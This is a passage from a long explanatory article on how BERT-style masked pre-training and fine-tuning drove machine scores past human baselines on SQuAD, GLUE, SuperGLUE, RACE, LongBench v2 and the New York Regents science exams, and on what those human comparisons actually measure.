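Whole-word masking helps more when the tokenizer splits more words, which is strong evidence that it works for the reason Google gives. This pattern also makes the 20% harder to explain, since the tokenizer in Google's models splits few words. SQuAD 1.1 is a different test from SQuAD 2.0, and some of the gain may be due to chance in pre-training. The effect on span answers is probably real, but with a normal vocabulary it may well be closer to half a point than to two points.

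### Whole-word masking in Chinese

Whole-word masking should suit Chinese well. The Chinese BERT treats each character as a piece, and many words have two or more characters. In the word for "model", 模型, the original program could hide the first character and leave the second as a clue. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so *Pre-Training with Whole Word Masking for Chinese BERT* (Cui, Che and colleagues, 2019) used a separate program to find the word boundaries.

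They fine-tuned each model ten times per task and reported both the best and the average score. On CMRC 2018, a Chinese reading test similar to SQuAD, the best F1 rose from 87.0 to 87.4 and the average from 86.3 to 86.7. The average also rose from 41.3 to 43.9 on a set of harder questions from the same benchmark, and from 77.5 to 78.0 on the Chinese part of XNLI, a multilingual test similar to MultiNLI.

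These repeated runs show how easily a single run can mislead. On CMRC 2018, the best of the original Chinese BERT's ten runs scored 0.7 points above its average. Whole-word masking gained 0.4 points, so that best run would have beaten an average run of the model trained with whole-word masking.

The comparison also has a flaw that repeated fine-tuning can't fix. Cui and colleagues started with the finished Chinese BERT and trained it for another 200,000 steps with whole-word masking. They didn't give another copy the same extra training with the original masking, so some of the gain may come from the longer training. On the other hand, a model that has already learned from a million steps of easy blanks may benefit less from hard ones, which could be why the gain was much smaller than the one Levine and colleagues found with their shortest list.

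### Blanks longer than a word

A neighbouring word can make a hidden word easy to guess, just as a neighbouring piece can. "Denver" is easy to guess if the next word is "Broncos". To prevent this, Joshi and colleagues hid whole stretches of text when training their model SpanBERT. Their program draws a length between one and ten words, with shorter lengths more likely, then picks a random starting point. The average length is 3.8 words. About 22% of the stretches are a single word and 3% are ten words long.

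SpanBERT is also trained to predict each hidden piece from only the vectors of the visible pieces just before and after the gap and the hidden piece's position in the gap. The loss for each hidden piece is the sum of the losses from this prediction and the ordinary one. The extra task is meant to make the model store information about a whole stretch at its edges, which a SQuAD model uses to find the start and end of an answer.

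SpanBERT scored an F1 of 94.6 on SQuAD 1.1, 3.4 points above the human score, and 88.7 on SQuAD 2.0, 0.7 points below it. Google's BERT scored 91.3 and 83.3 in the same comparison. The longer blanks account for only part of the improvement. On SQuAD 2.0, Joshi and colleagues gained 2.6 points by retraining BERT with better settings and more steps, and 0.7 by training on single long texts. The longer blanks and the additional task together added the other 2.1.

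Random stretches often start or end in the middle of a phrase. Levine and colleagues therefore used pointwise mutual information (PMI) to find words that belong together. For two words, PMI is ln(p(both) / (p(first) × p(second))), where p(both) is how often the pair occurs and the denominator is how often it would occur if the words were independent. In their training text, "book is" occurs 34,772 times and "boolean algebra" only 849 times. Yet "boolean algebra" ranks around 16,000th among word pairs by PMI and "book is" around 760,000th, because "book" and "is" are both common and often appear together by chance.

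Longer phrases need an extra step, since "Kuala Lumpur is" would score highly just because it contains "Kuala Lumpur". Levine and colleagues split each phrase in every possible way, calculated the measure for each split and kept the lowest result. For "Kuala Lumpur is", the lowest comes from splitting off "is", which could follow almost anything. They compiled a list of 800,000 phrases of two to five words, which cover about half of the training text, and hid each phrase as a unit.

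Both groups ran comparisons that differed only in which parts of the text were masked. The second comparison includes RACE, the benchmark made from Chinese pupils' English exams.

| Test | Single pieces | Whole words | Random stretches | PMI phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues, SQuAD 2.0 F1 | 83.8 | 84.3 | 85.4 | – |
| Joshi and colleagues, MultiNLI | 86.7 | 86.3 | 87.0 | – |
| Levine and colleagues, SQuAD 2.0 F1 | 79.6 | – | 80.3 | 81.4 |
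| Levine and colleagues, RACE | 66.2 | – | 66.9 | 68.4 |

Masking PMI phrases gave the best results and matched masking random stretches on SQuAD 2.0 in about half as many training steps. When Levine and colleagues trained the models 2.4 times as long on the same text, the PMI model's lead on the SQuAD 2.0 development set shrank from 1.1 to 0.6 F1 points. Training on more text improved the PMI model further, raising its RACE score to 73.2, just below the Mechanical Turk workers' 73.3.

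The models that did better on reading tests were worse at the original exercise of predicting single hidden pieces. When Levine and colleagues hid one piece at a time, the model trained on single pieces did about as well as if it were choosing between three equally likely options, compared with 22 for the PMI model. Training on easy blanks makes a model good at filling them, but that skill seems to help little on a reading test.

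### How much text to hide

All these experiments kept the masking rate at 15%. According to Devlin's *Contextual Word Representations with BERT and Other Pre-trained Language Models*, a lower rate makes training too expensive and a higher one leaves too little context. Wettig and colleagues tested this claim and found that models of about BERT-Large's size did best at 40%. Raising the rate from 15% to 40% increased F1 on SQuAD 1.1 from 88.0 to 89.8 and accuracy on MultiNLI from 84.2 to 84.5. The best rates for smaller models were 20% and 15%. The large model still scored 86.2 on SQuAD when pre-trained with 80% of the text hidden, while a model without pre-training scored 10.8.

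A higher masking rate gives the model more predictions to learn from but makes each one harder by hiding more of the text. Wettig and colleagues separated these effects by using two copies of each text and hiding a different 20% in each, so the model still trained on predicting 40% of the text. This scored 85.7 on MultiNLI, compared with 84.5 for the usual 40% masking and 84.1 for the usual 20%. At 40%, the benefit of the extra predictions therefore outweighs the harm from hiding more text. Using several copies of each text gives better results for the same number of training steps, but multiplies the computation.

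The masking rate also affects whether it is better to mask single pieces or phrases. At 15%, the probability of hiding both pieces of a two-piece phrase by chance is 0.15², or 2.25%. At 40%, it is 16%, about seven times as high. Wettig and colleagues found that random masking at 40% hid complete phrases about as often as PMI masking at 15%. With each method at its best rate, random masking of single pieces did as well as masking random stretches or PMI phrases, or better. Much of the advantage of the more elaborate methods may therefore come from comparisons at a rate that was too low for random masking of single pieces.

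Caution is warranted here too, because Wettig and colleagues used a short, low-compute training recipe, and with longer training the 40% masking rate was only about as good as 15%. They also lacked the resources to repeat the pre-training runs.

Model size had at least as large an effect as any of these choices. On SQuAD 1.1, BERT-Large beat BERT-Base by 2.4 F1 points, more than Google gained from whole-word masking. Devlin concluded from the tests of T5, a later Google model with up to 11 billion parameters, that larger models and more text helped a lot, while the exact masking strategy "doesn't matter that much".

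### From masked words to the next word

The leading models of 2025 and 2026 learn mainly by predicting the next word, the approach that BERT's creators had moved away from. Its main advantage is that the model can write by predicting a word, adding it to the text and predicting the one after that, so each choice takes the earlier ones into account. BERT fills its blanks independently of each other, so two words that are each plausible may not fit together. Next-word prediction also provides a training signal from every piece of the text, compared with 15% of the pieces for BERT.

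In 2020 BERT's approach still looked competitive at large scale. Levine and colleagues noted that OpenAI's GPT-3, a next-word model, had been the first to exceed 100 billion parameters, and predicted that models using the text on both sides of a missing word would soon follow. But developers of the leading general-purpose models mostly stayed with next-word prediction.

Masked-word models remain useful when the whole text is available from the start and the output is short, as in sorting documents, matching search queries to pages or marking an answer in a passage. SQuAD is a task of this kind, and its format suits BERT unusually well because the model never has to generate text.

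## How fine-tuning moved the reading leaderboards

After pre-training, BERT can fill in blanks, but it has no way to mark an answer in a passage. Fine-tuning for SQuAD adds two vectors of 1,024 numbers each to BERT-Large's 340 million parameters. It then adjusts all the parameters, old and new, on SQuAD's training questions.

In *BERT*, Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned their model on these questions in three passes, with batches of 32. That took about 8,200 training steps, compared with a million in pre-training. Fine-tuning of this kind can take as little as half an hour on a single Cloud TPU, a unit of Google's specialised chips. Because it took so little computing, many teams could enter the leaderboards with the same pre-trained model. One of them passed the human score on SQuAD 2.0 less than five months after BERT's first entry there.

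### Scoring the start and end of an answer

A fine-tuned model finds an answer in four steps:

1. It takes the question and the passage as one sequence, with a marker at the front and another between the two. Attention runs across the whole sequence, so the final vector for each piece of the passage also depends on the question.
2. It computes a start score, S·Tᵢ, for each piece i. Tᵢ is the piece's final vector and S is the first of the two new vectors. The dot means multiplying their numbers pair by pair and adding up the results.
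3. It computes an end score, E·Tᵢ, in the same way with the second new vector, E.
4. It computes S·Tᵢ + E·Tⱼ for every start i and end j, except where the end would come before the start. The highest sum marks the answer.

For training, the model turns the scores into probabilities. The probability that the answer starts at piece i is exp(S·Tᵢ) / Σₖ exp(S·Tₖ), where the sum runs over all pieces. The probability for the end uses the same formula with E in place of S. The loss is −ln(p) for the correct start plus −ln(p) for the correct end.

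Take the question about what causes precipitation to fall, and suppose that the relevant words of the passage get these made-up scores, with all other words far behind:

| Piece | Start score | Start probability | End score | End probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| falls | 0 | 3.5% | 1 | 4.7% |
| under | 2 | 25.9% | 0 | 1.7% |
| gravity | 3 | 70.5% | 4 | 93.6% |

"Gravity" scores highest, with 3 + 4 = 7, and "under gravity" scores 2 + 4 = 6. The loss is about 0.4. Both answers show the same understanding of the passage, but only "Gravity" is an exact match. Fine-tuning teaches the model which of two such answers is likely to be in the answer key.

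For SQuAD 2.0, the model also needs a way to abstain. Devlin and colleagues used the marker at the front of the sequence, whose final vector is C. In training, they treated an unanswerable question as having an answer span that starts and ends at this marker. The score for "no answer" is S·C + E·C, and the model answers only if its best span beats this score by more than a threshold, τ. If "no answer" scores 5.5 in the example, "gravity" beats it by 1.5, so the model answers if τ is 1 and abstains if τ is 2. As usual, they set τ on the development set.

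Tasks with a fixed set of labels need even simpler additions to the model. For most GLUE tasks, the model uses only C and one new vector per label, or 3,072 new numbers for MultiNLI's three labels. For multiple-choice questions, it processes the text once with each option and picks the option with the highest score. Devlin and colleagues did this on SWAG, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a scene. BERT-Large scored 86.3%, above the 85.0% of a human expert but below the 88.0% that people got when five answered each question.

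### The record on SQuAD

BERT was the first single model to beat the human F1 score on SQuAD 1.1, but other systems had already closed the gap. One had passed the human exact-match score nine months earlier, and Microsoft's nlnet, an ensemble, had passed the human F1 nine days before BERT did. The scores below are from Stanford University's leaderboard.

| Date | System on SQuAD 1.1 | EM | Human EM | F1 | Human F1 |
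|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2018 | nlnet, ensemble | 86.0 | 82.3 | 91.7 | 91.2 |
| 5 October 2018 | BERT, single model | 85.1 | 82.3 | 91.8 | 91.2 |
| 5 October 2018 | BERT, ensemble | 87.4 | 82.3 | 93.2 | 91.2 |
| 21 May 2019 | XLNet, single model | 89.9 | 82.3 | 95.1 | 91.2 |
| 24 July 2021 | ANNA, single model | 90.6 | 82.3 | 95.7 | 91.2 |

On SQuAD 2.0, which came out in June 2018, BERT mattered much more:

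| Date | System on SQuAD 2.0 | EM | Human EM | F1 | Human F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 May 2018 | DocQA + ELMo, single model | 63.4 | 86.8 | 66.3 | 89.5 |
| 5 November 2018 | MIR-MRC (F-Net), single model | 74.8 | 86.8 | 78.0 | 89.5 |
| 8 November 2018 | BERT, single model | 80.0 | 86.8 | 83.1 | 89.5 |
| 5 March 2019 | Google's extended BERT, ensemble | 86.7 | 86.8 | 89.1 | 89.5 |
| 20 March 2019 | BERT + DAE + AoA, ensemble | 87.1 | 86.8 | 89.5 | 89.5 |
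| 18 September 2019 | ALBERT, ensemble | 89.7 | 86.8 | 92.2 | 89.5 |
| 4 June 2021 | IE-Net, ensemble | 90.9 | 86.8 | 93.2 | 89.5 |

BERT closed 44% of the F1 gap between the best earlier system and humans. Every system that took the lead after that, until one passed the human scores, has BERT in its name. The first to pass them was an ensemble by a Chinese team from the Harbin Institute of Technology and the company iFLYTEK. It beat the human exact match score by only 28 questions and the human F1 score by only 0.02 points.

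No single model beat both human scores on SQuAD 2.0, F1 and exact match, until July 2019. That month, Facebook's RoBERTa passed the human F1 by 0.3 points but fell one question short on exact match. Six days later, an anonymous entry called UPM beat both scores.

### GLUE, SuperGLUE and RACE

The human score on GLUE is 87.1. According to Wang and colleagues, the best early model that used only pre-trained vectors for individual words scored 63.7, and a model built on ELMo, an earlier pre-trained network, scored 66.5. OpenAI's first GPT model then scored 72.8, and BERT scored 80.2 (80.5 in BERT's own paper). By early July 2019, XLNet had passed the human score with 88.4.

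Even then, the best systems were ahead of people on only four of the nine tasks. On RTE, where systems judge whether one text follows from another, they trailed by almost eight points. The average also depended heavily on one peculiar task, WNLI, where systems work out what a pronoun refers to. For a long time, many teams submitted the most common answer to every WNLI question, which gets 65.1% right. In the months before the average passed the human score, researchers found a way to generate extra training examples and raised the WNLI score to 90.4%. That difference adds 2.8 points to the GLUE average, more than twice XLNet's lead over people.

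SuperGLUE was supposed to last longer, and Wang and colleagues expected that significant progress on it would require "substantive innovations" in areas such as learning from fewer examples. At its launch in May 2019, people led the best BERT model by nearly 20 points. RoBERTa scored 84.6 that summer, and Google's T5 scored 88.9 in October, 0.9 points below the human score of 89.8. In January 2021, an ensemble of Microsoft's DeBERTa models passed the human score with 90.3, and a single DeBERTa model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 89.9. DeBERTa changed how attention works by keeping the meaning of each piece of text and its position in separate vectors. But more text, longer training and, in T5's case, 11 billion parameters had already closed most of the gap by October 2019.

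The best models scored about 43% on RACE in 2017. In 2018, GPT scored 59.0% and BERT-Large scored 72.0%, just below the crowdworkers' 73.3%. XLNet then scored 81.8% and RoBERTa 83.2%. In September 2019, a single ALBERT model scored 86.5% and an ensemble scored 89.4%. The ensemble's score was 16 points above the crowdworkers' score but 5 points below the estimated ceiling.

### Where the gains came from

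It is hard to tell from a leaderboard why scores rose, because teams usually changed several things at once. Published experiments that change one thing at a time help, but most of them report single-model scores on the development set. Google's whole-word masking figures are probably also single-model development-set scores, so the best F1 among them, 92.9, isn't directly comparable to BERT's leaderboard F1 of 93.2, which an ensemble achieved on the test set.

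BERT-Base has almost the same size and structure as GPT, but it uses the text on both sides of each word and was trained on more text. It averaged 79.6 over eight GLUE tasks, compared with 75.1 for GPT, and BERT-Large averaged 2.5 points more than BERT-Base. The largest gains over GPT came on tasks with few training examples. BERT-Large was 14.1 points better on RTE, which has 2,500 examples, and 15.1 points better on judging whether sentences are grammatical, which has 8,500. It was only 1.8 points better on identifying duplicate Quora questions, which has far more examples. Pre-training seems to replace labelled examples, so it helps less where there are already plenty. Small datasets also made BERT-Large's fine-tuning unstable, so Devlin and colleagues ran it several times and kept the model that did best on the development set.

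A model can get some of this benefit without using both sides of the text during pre-training. The left-only version of BERT-Base scored 10.1 F1 points below the two-sided version on SQuAD 1.1, but adding a new layer that processed the text in both directions during fine-tuning recovered 7.1 of those points.

The Chinese company Xiaoi submitted two BERT models to SQuAD 1.1 a day apart in July 2019. The one labelled with whole-word masking had an F1 of 94.4, and the other had 92.6. This 1.7-point difference on the secret test set is close to the 1.4 and 1.8 points in Google's comparison of masking schemes. It may not be independent evidence, because Xiaoi probably started from the models Google had released, and any luck in Google's pre-training runs would then have carried over. The two entries may also have differed in ways their names don't show.

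**More text and longer training.** RoBERTa has the same structure as BERT-Large, so it shows what training alone can do. Facebook's researchers improved the training step by step and measured F1 on the SQuAD 2.0 development set:

| Training | F1 |
|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 81.8 |
| RoBERTa's recipe, about the same collection of text | 87.3 |
| Ten times as much text, same number of steps | 87.7 |
| Three times as many steps | 88.7 |
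| Five times as many steps | 89.4 |

The first set of changes accounted for 5.5 points of RoBERTa's 7.6-point gain over BERT. It dropped the task of predicting whether one stretch of text follows another, hid different words each time a text came up, and used much larger batches. Because of the larger batches, even this first RoBERTa model processed about three times as much text as BERT, counting repeats. BERT had stopped training too early. A larger collection of training text added only 0.4 points until the model also trained for longer.

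ALBERT, from Google and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, uses the same parameters in every layer. In tests with smaller models, this sharing lowered the average score by 1.5 to 2.5 points. But it saved enough parameters that ALBERT's vectors could be four times as long as BERT-Large's while the model used only 235 million parameters. The longer vectors more than made up for the loss, though they required much more computation.

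**Extra questions.** Before fine-tuning BERT on SQuAD 1.1, Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned it on questions from TriviaQA. This raised F1 on the development set by 0.2 points for a single model and 0.4 for an ensemble. Questions written by a model seem to have helped more on SQuAD 2.0. Google's own entries there add one ingredient after another, at least by their names:

| Google's entries on SQuAD 2.0 | F1 | Gain |
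|---|---|---|
| BERT, single model, November 2018 | 83.1 | – |
| With synthetic questions, January 2019 | 85.8 | 2.7 |
| With longer blanks in pre-training as well, March 2019 | 87.7 | 1.9 |
| Ensemble of such models, March 2019 | 89.1 | 1.4 |

Together these steps closed all but 0.3 points of the 6.4-point gap that BERT had left.

Combining models into ensembles added 1.3 F1 points for BERT on SQuAD 1.1, 1.4 for Google's entry in the table and 1.3 for ALBERT on SQuAD 2.0. BERT's ensemble consisted of seven models with different pre-training checkpoints and different random starting points for fine-tuning. It beat the human F1 by 1.9 points, compared with 0.6 for the single model. The human score on SQuAD 1.1 uses one worker's answer per question, whereas the score on SQuAD 2.0 combines several people's answers by vote.

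### From fine-tuning to prompts

General-purpose models such as ChatGPT are used without changing their parameters for the task. The user puts the passage and the question into a prompt, sometimes with a few solved examples, and the model writes an answer.

At first, prompting worked much worse than fine-tuning. In 2020, OpenAI tested the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on several of these benchmarks. On SQuAD 2.0 it scored an F1 of 59.5 without examples and 69.8 with 16, compared with 83.1 for the far smaller BERT-Large in 2018. On RACE's high-school questions it scored 46.8%, compared with 69.4% for the crowdworkers. With 32 examples per task, it scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE, slightly above a fine-tuned BERT-Large and 18 points below people. On WiC, the task about word senses, it did no better than guessing.

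Some of the shortfall on SQuAD probably came from the answer format. Sixteen examples give a model little indication of whether the answer key uses "gravity" or "under gravity", and the model may write a phrase that isn't in the passage.

Developers of leading models now rarely report scores on these tests. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5*, a launch announcement from February 2026, compares six models on dozens of benchmarks, but not on SQuAD, GLUE, SuperGLUE or RACE. A company that wanted an official SQuAD score would also have to give its model to Stanford, which makers of closed models are unlikely to do. Recent evidence on how prompted models compare with human readers therefore comes mostly from newer tests with much longer texts.

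### Long documents and a time limit

*LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) contains 503 four-option questions about novels, legal documents, financial reports, computer code and other long texts. The median length of the texts is 54,000 words. Models need the texts to do well, since GPT-4o scored 50.1% with them and 33.1% without.

The human score of 53.7% comes from 24 reviewers with suitable academic backgrounds, who could search within the files and answer "I don't know" after 15 minutes. Reading the median document at 250 words a minute would take 3.6 hours, so 15 minutes would cover about 7% of it. The score therefore measures educated people's ability to search a long document in a hurry. The reviewers also earned a flat 25 yuan per question, which gave them little reason to take their time, although the researchers did spot checks.

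OpenAI's o1-preview, which works through a problem at length before answering, scored 57.7%, above the human score in the paper that introduced the test. This first lead was uncertain because, with 503 questions, the 95% interval around the human score is 4.4 points either way. People also answered "I don't know" to 8% of the questions, and random guesses on those would have added two points to the human score.

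The researchers' selection process also lowered the human score. They sent a question back to its writer for revision if a reviewer found the right answer within three minutes, which happened to 7% of submissions. If those questions had stayed in, the human score would have been roughly 57%. The researchers also sent back questions that three models all answered correctly, but these were small, fast models, so the filter did less to lower the scores of the stronger models that came later.

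Those later models have a clearer lead. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has 63.3% on the LongBench v2 leaderboard, and Alibaba Cloud reports 68.2% for Gemini 3 Pro and 64.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. It also reports only 54.5% for GPT-5.2, less than the much older o1-preview, which suggests that test settings matter a good deal. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), which introduces a Korean model, breaks down the scores by length:

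| Reader | All | Under 32,000 words | 32,000 to 128,000 | Over 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 15 minutes | 53.7 | 47.2 | 59.1 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 64.6 | 67.2 | 65.1 | 59.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 63.8 | 70.6 | 59.5 | 61.1 |
| A.X K2 | 62.2 | 67.2 | 60.0 | 58.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 61.4 | 65.0 | 61.9 | 54.6 |

People did worst on the shortest documents, where one would expect a time limit to hurt them least. The mix of tasks explains at least some of this. They got only 22% right, below chance, on the 50 questions that require comparing several academic texts, with a median length of 27,000 words. On documents of medium length, the models' leads range from 0.4 to 6.0 points, all within the margin of error for 215 questions.

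Scores by difficulty are even less suitable for comparing models with people. The "easy" questions are the ones the human reviewer answered correctly within ten minutes, so people score 100% on them by definition. On the "hard" ones, people score 25.1%, the same as guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro gets 75% of the easy questions and 56% of the hard ones, so it looks worse than people on the first set and far better on the second, but only because of how the researchers divided the questions.

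People still score higher than models on some other long-document tests. One is MMLongBench-Doc, whose documents contain tables and images as well as text. *VistaTree* (2026) gives the human experts' F1 as 66.0, while the best model in Alibaba Cloud's table, Claude Opus 4.5, scores 61.9. The four-point difference may not mean much, because the human score is for the original version of the test and Alibaba Cloud doesn't specify which version its scores are for.

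*LongSocialBench* (Liu, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap on 1,462 four-option questions about long online discussions. One question asks where a chain of replies turns from a dispute about privilege to one about wages. Five human readers averaged 72.4%, and the best of 18 models, Claude Opus 4.7, got 63.0%. When the researchers gave the models only the relevant part of the discussion, their average rose from 43.9% to 55.0%, still below the human average, so finding the right comments was only part of the difficulty. The study came out in October 2026 but didn't include the strongest models available by then.

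The human score is uncertain here too. Before releasing the questions, Liu and colleagues had a second trained contributor answer each one from the same material the models get. These contributors chose the expected answer 91.4% of the time, on a set that still contained 91 questions the researchers later removed. The best model is 28 points behind that score, instead of 9.

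## How fine-tuned models passed school science exams

School science exams usually don't include a passage to read, so a program has to get its facts elsewhere. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (AI2) worked on this problem for six years. In September 2019 its program Aristo got 91.6% on a set of questions from New York State's Regents science exam for eighth-graders, who are 13 or 14 years old. AI2 (2019) announced the result as the conclusion of its work on grade-school science exams. The press compared Aristo with pupils, as in The Week's *Artificial intelligence is now as smart as an 8th grader*.

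Fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa models accounted for most of Aristo's performance, as they had for the results on the reading leaderboards. Nobody had given the same set of questions to students, so there was no human score to compare with Aristo's.

### From 59% to 92%

The project grew out of a plan by Paul Allen, the Microsoft co-founder, for a "Digital Aristotle" that would store and apply scientific knowledge. In a 2003 pilot, researchers encoded 70 pages of a chemistry textbook and the questions by hand. A larger project failed to scale this up. AI2 started again in 2013 with elementary science and required the program to take every question exactly as written.

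*Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge* (Schoenick, Clark and colleagues, 2016) describes a public contest that AI2 also ran, which drew 780 teams and ended in February 2016. The final test mixed 2,583 real eighth-grade questions with more than 18,000 artificial ones so that nobody could answer them by hand. Guessing would have scored 25%, and a simple search of Wikipedia scored 40.7%. The winner, Chaim Linhart, scored 59.3%. Linhart estimated that search alone could reach 55%, and the other points came from clues such as the length of the answers. All three prizewinners thought that reaching 80% would take deeper reasoning about what the questions mean.

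*From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) compares Aristo's 91.6% with that 59.3%. But the two scores come from different exams, and the Regents questions were probably easier for a program. Aristo's search component, which just looks for a sentence that states the answer, got 66.6% of them right by itself. The best component that didn't use BERT or RoBERTa scored 69.1% on the same questions. Measured from that score, the gain is 22.5 points instead of 32.3, which still removes 73% of the errors.

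### How the solver picks an option

Aristo combines several programs, called solvers, that each rate the answer options. The most important ones use BERT or RoBERTa and work in four steps:

1. For each option, a search engine looks up the question together with that option in a large collection of web and science texts. The solver keeps up to ten of the best sentences.
2. It joins the sentences, the question and the option into one sequence, cut to fit 256 word pieces. A four-option question produces four sequences.
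3. The model processes each sequence separately and turns the final vector of the marker at the front into a single score, sᵢ.
4. A softmax, the same formula as for the start and end scores on SQuAD, turns the four scores into probabilities: pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). The loss is again −ln(p) for the correct option.

One exam question asks what happens to the particles in a block of iron when the block melts. Suppose that the search finds the sentence "As the heat of a particle increases, the particles move faster." The scores in this table are made up:

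| Option | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The particles gain mass | 1 | 2.7 | 4.1% |
| The particles contain less energy | 0 | 1.0 | 1.5% |
| The particles move more rapidly | 4 | 54.6 | 83.1% |
| The particles increase in volume | 2 | 7.4 | 11.2% |

The solver picks "move more rapidly", with a loss of about 0.19. This requires connecting "melted" with "heat" and "more rapidly" with "faster". A program that only counted shared words could easily pick "increase in volume", because the sentence contains "increases".

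A specialist solver for questions about more and less retrieved the sentence from a database of 50,000 such statements. It also tracks the direction of change, so if the iron cooled instead of melting, the solver would choose "contain less energy". Such questions are rare, and Clark and colleagues left this solver out of their results.

### Training and combining the models

The researchers first fine-tuned BERT on the 87,866 training questions of RACE, the English exams for Chinese pupils. RACE isn't about science, but its questions have the right form, with a text, a question and four options. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,992 science questions: 4,957 from OpenBookQA (a set of elementary science questions), 3,370 from ARC and 665 from the twelfth-grade Regents biology exam. ARC's training set includes 125 questions from other years of the eighth-grade exam, so Aristo was trained on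 the same kind of test it was evaluated on.

They did this with three versions of BERT-Large (cased, uncased, and cased with whole-word masking) and added a fourth model that got no background sentences. A second solver used RoBERTa in the same way, in two versions, with and without the RACE stage.

The solvers' scores aren't directly comparable, so Aristo first uses a logistic regression, a simple formula fitted to the training questions, to turn each solver's score for an option into a confidence between 0 and 1. A second logistic regression combines these confidences: 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + Σ βₛcₛ))), where cₛ is the confidence of solver s and βₛ is its weight.

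Suppose, again with invented numbers, that β₀ is −3, the BERT solver has a weight of 4 and the search solver has a weight of 1. If their confidences in "move more rapidly" are 0.8 and 0.3, the sum is 0.5 and the combined confidence is 62%. If their confidences in "increase in volume" are 0.2 and 0.6, the sum is −1.6 and the combined confidence is 17%. Aristo chooses "move more rapidly", the option with BERT's higher confidence, even though the search solver gives higher confidence to "increase in volume".

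| Test | Questions | Best solver without BERT or RoBERTa | BERT solver | RoBERTa solver | Aristo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regents, 4th grade | 109 | 69.7 | 86.2 | 88.1 | 89.9 |
| Regents, 8th grade | 119 | 69.1 | 86.6 | 88.2 | 91.6 |
| Regents, 12th grade | 632 | 56.0 | 75.5 | 82.3 | 83.5 |
| ARC, Easy Set | 2,376 | 77.8 | 81.8 | 82.9 | 87.0 |
| ARC, Challenge Set | 1,172 | 37.4 | 57.6 | 64.6 | 64.3 |

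The eighth-grade score that made the news comes from only 119 questions, of which Aristo answered 109 correctly. With two fewer correct answers, it would have scored below 90%. The 95% confidence interval is about 87% to 97%. The twelfth-grade score is more precise, with an interval of about plus or minus three points.

Combining solvers helped on every question set except the Challenge Set, where Aristo did slightly worse than RoBERTa alone. The Challenge Set is defined as questions that two of Aristo's older solvers get wrong, so their votes could only push Aristo toward wrong answers.

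### Checks on the result

Six years of work on one exam can produce a program that does well on its own test questions and little else. To check for this, the researchers ran Aristo on the exams from 2017 to 2019, which they had not used in the project. It scored 92.9% at fourth grade and 93.3% at eighth grade, which rules out most overfitting to the older questions. However, RoBERTa's pre-training text, much of it from the web, may have included some of these exams, since the state posts them online.

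The answer options can also contain clues to the right answer. The researchers retrained a RoBERTa model on the options alone, without the question or any background text. It scored 37.8% on the eighth-grade exam and 47.9% on the twelfth-grade exam, where the answers are longer. If the model guesses whenever it finds no clue, a score of 37.8% means it finds one in about 17% of questions. That share isn't negligible, but it's too small to explain a score of 91.6%.

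In the hardest check, the researchers added four wrong options to each question. They drew about 100 candidates per question from the correct answers to other questions and kept the four that RoBERTa was most likely to choose. Scores fell by more than 40 points. After further training on questions of this kind, a single RoBERTa model scored 59.5% across all the tests, compared with 69.1% on the original questions. Asked what we call the condition of the air outdoors at a certain time of day, the model chose "weather" from the original four options and "gradient" from the eight.

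Some of the 9.6-point drop would happen to any solver that sometimes guesses, because the chance level falls from 25% to 12.5%. The model covered 59% of the distance from chance to a perfect score before the options were added, and 54% after. Clark and colleagues thought people would easily rule out many of the added options, but they didn't test any people.

Aristo's models also depend on the sentences that the search finds, and a simple search can miss useful text. *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset* (Boratko, Padigela and colleagues, 2018) had already reported cases where simple searches returned irrelevant sentences for ARC questions even though the collection contained enough to answer them. In their 2018 paper on ARC, Clark and colleagues estimated from a sample that its text collection mentions knowledge relevant to 95% of the Challenge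 questions.

### What the pass marks measure

Clark and colleagues had no student score to compare with, so they used the state's own standards. Under these standards, a score of 65% is "Meeting the Standards" and one above 85% is "Meeting the Standards with Distinction". If the standards also applied to their questions, Aristo would have earned the distinction.

The full exam is much broader than the part the researchers used. NYSUT, a teachers' union, describes a two-hour written part and a one-hour performance part, in which students do laboratory work, in its *Information Sheet Grade 8 Intermediate-Level Science Test*. The written part of the University of the State of New York's *Grade 8 Intermediate-Level Science Test* (2018) had 45 multiple-choice questions and 40 open-ended ones. The researchers left out every question that had a diagram or required a written answer. Excluding diagrams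 alone would have removed most of the written-answer questions, since only 38 of the 482 in 13 years of exams had no diagram.

The marks of 65 and 85 aren't percentages of correct answers either. The New York State Education Department's *Performance Levels Chart and Conversion Chart* (2019) combines up to 85 points for the written part and up to 50 for the laboratory part into a final mark. To get a mark of 85, a student with full laboratory points needs 68 written points, or 80%, while a student with no laboratory points needs all 85 written points.

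The chart makes it possible to work out what Aristo's 91.6% would be worth under different assumptions, if the 2019 exam had the same mix of questions as the 2018 one:

| Assumption | Written points | Laboratory points | Final mark | State's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91.6% on multiple choice, nothing else | 41 | 0 | 46 | Not Fully Meeting the Standards |
| 91.6% on the whole written part, no laboratory work | 78 | 0 | 78 | Meeting the Standards |
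| 91.6% on everything | 78 | 46 | 92 | Meeting the Standards with Distinction |

The real Aristo is closest to the first row, and even that row assumes it could handle multiple-choice questions with diagrams. It would have failed the full exam. The pass mark covers the whole exam, so we can't use it to judge whether eighth-graders would beat Aristo on the 119 questions it did answer.

New York has the kind of data that would settle this, at least for newer exams. The NY Science Standards Wiki's *Spring 2025 Grade 8 Science Test* reproduces state figures for the share of students who got each question right, including 34% on the first question, 61% on the sixth and 1% on the eighth. Averaging such figures over Aristo's questions would have given a proper human score, from a far more natural comparison group than crowdworkers.

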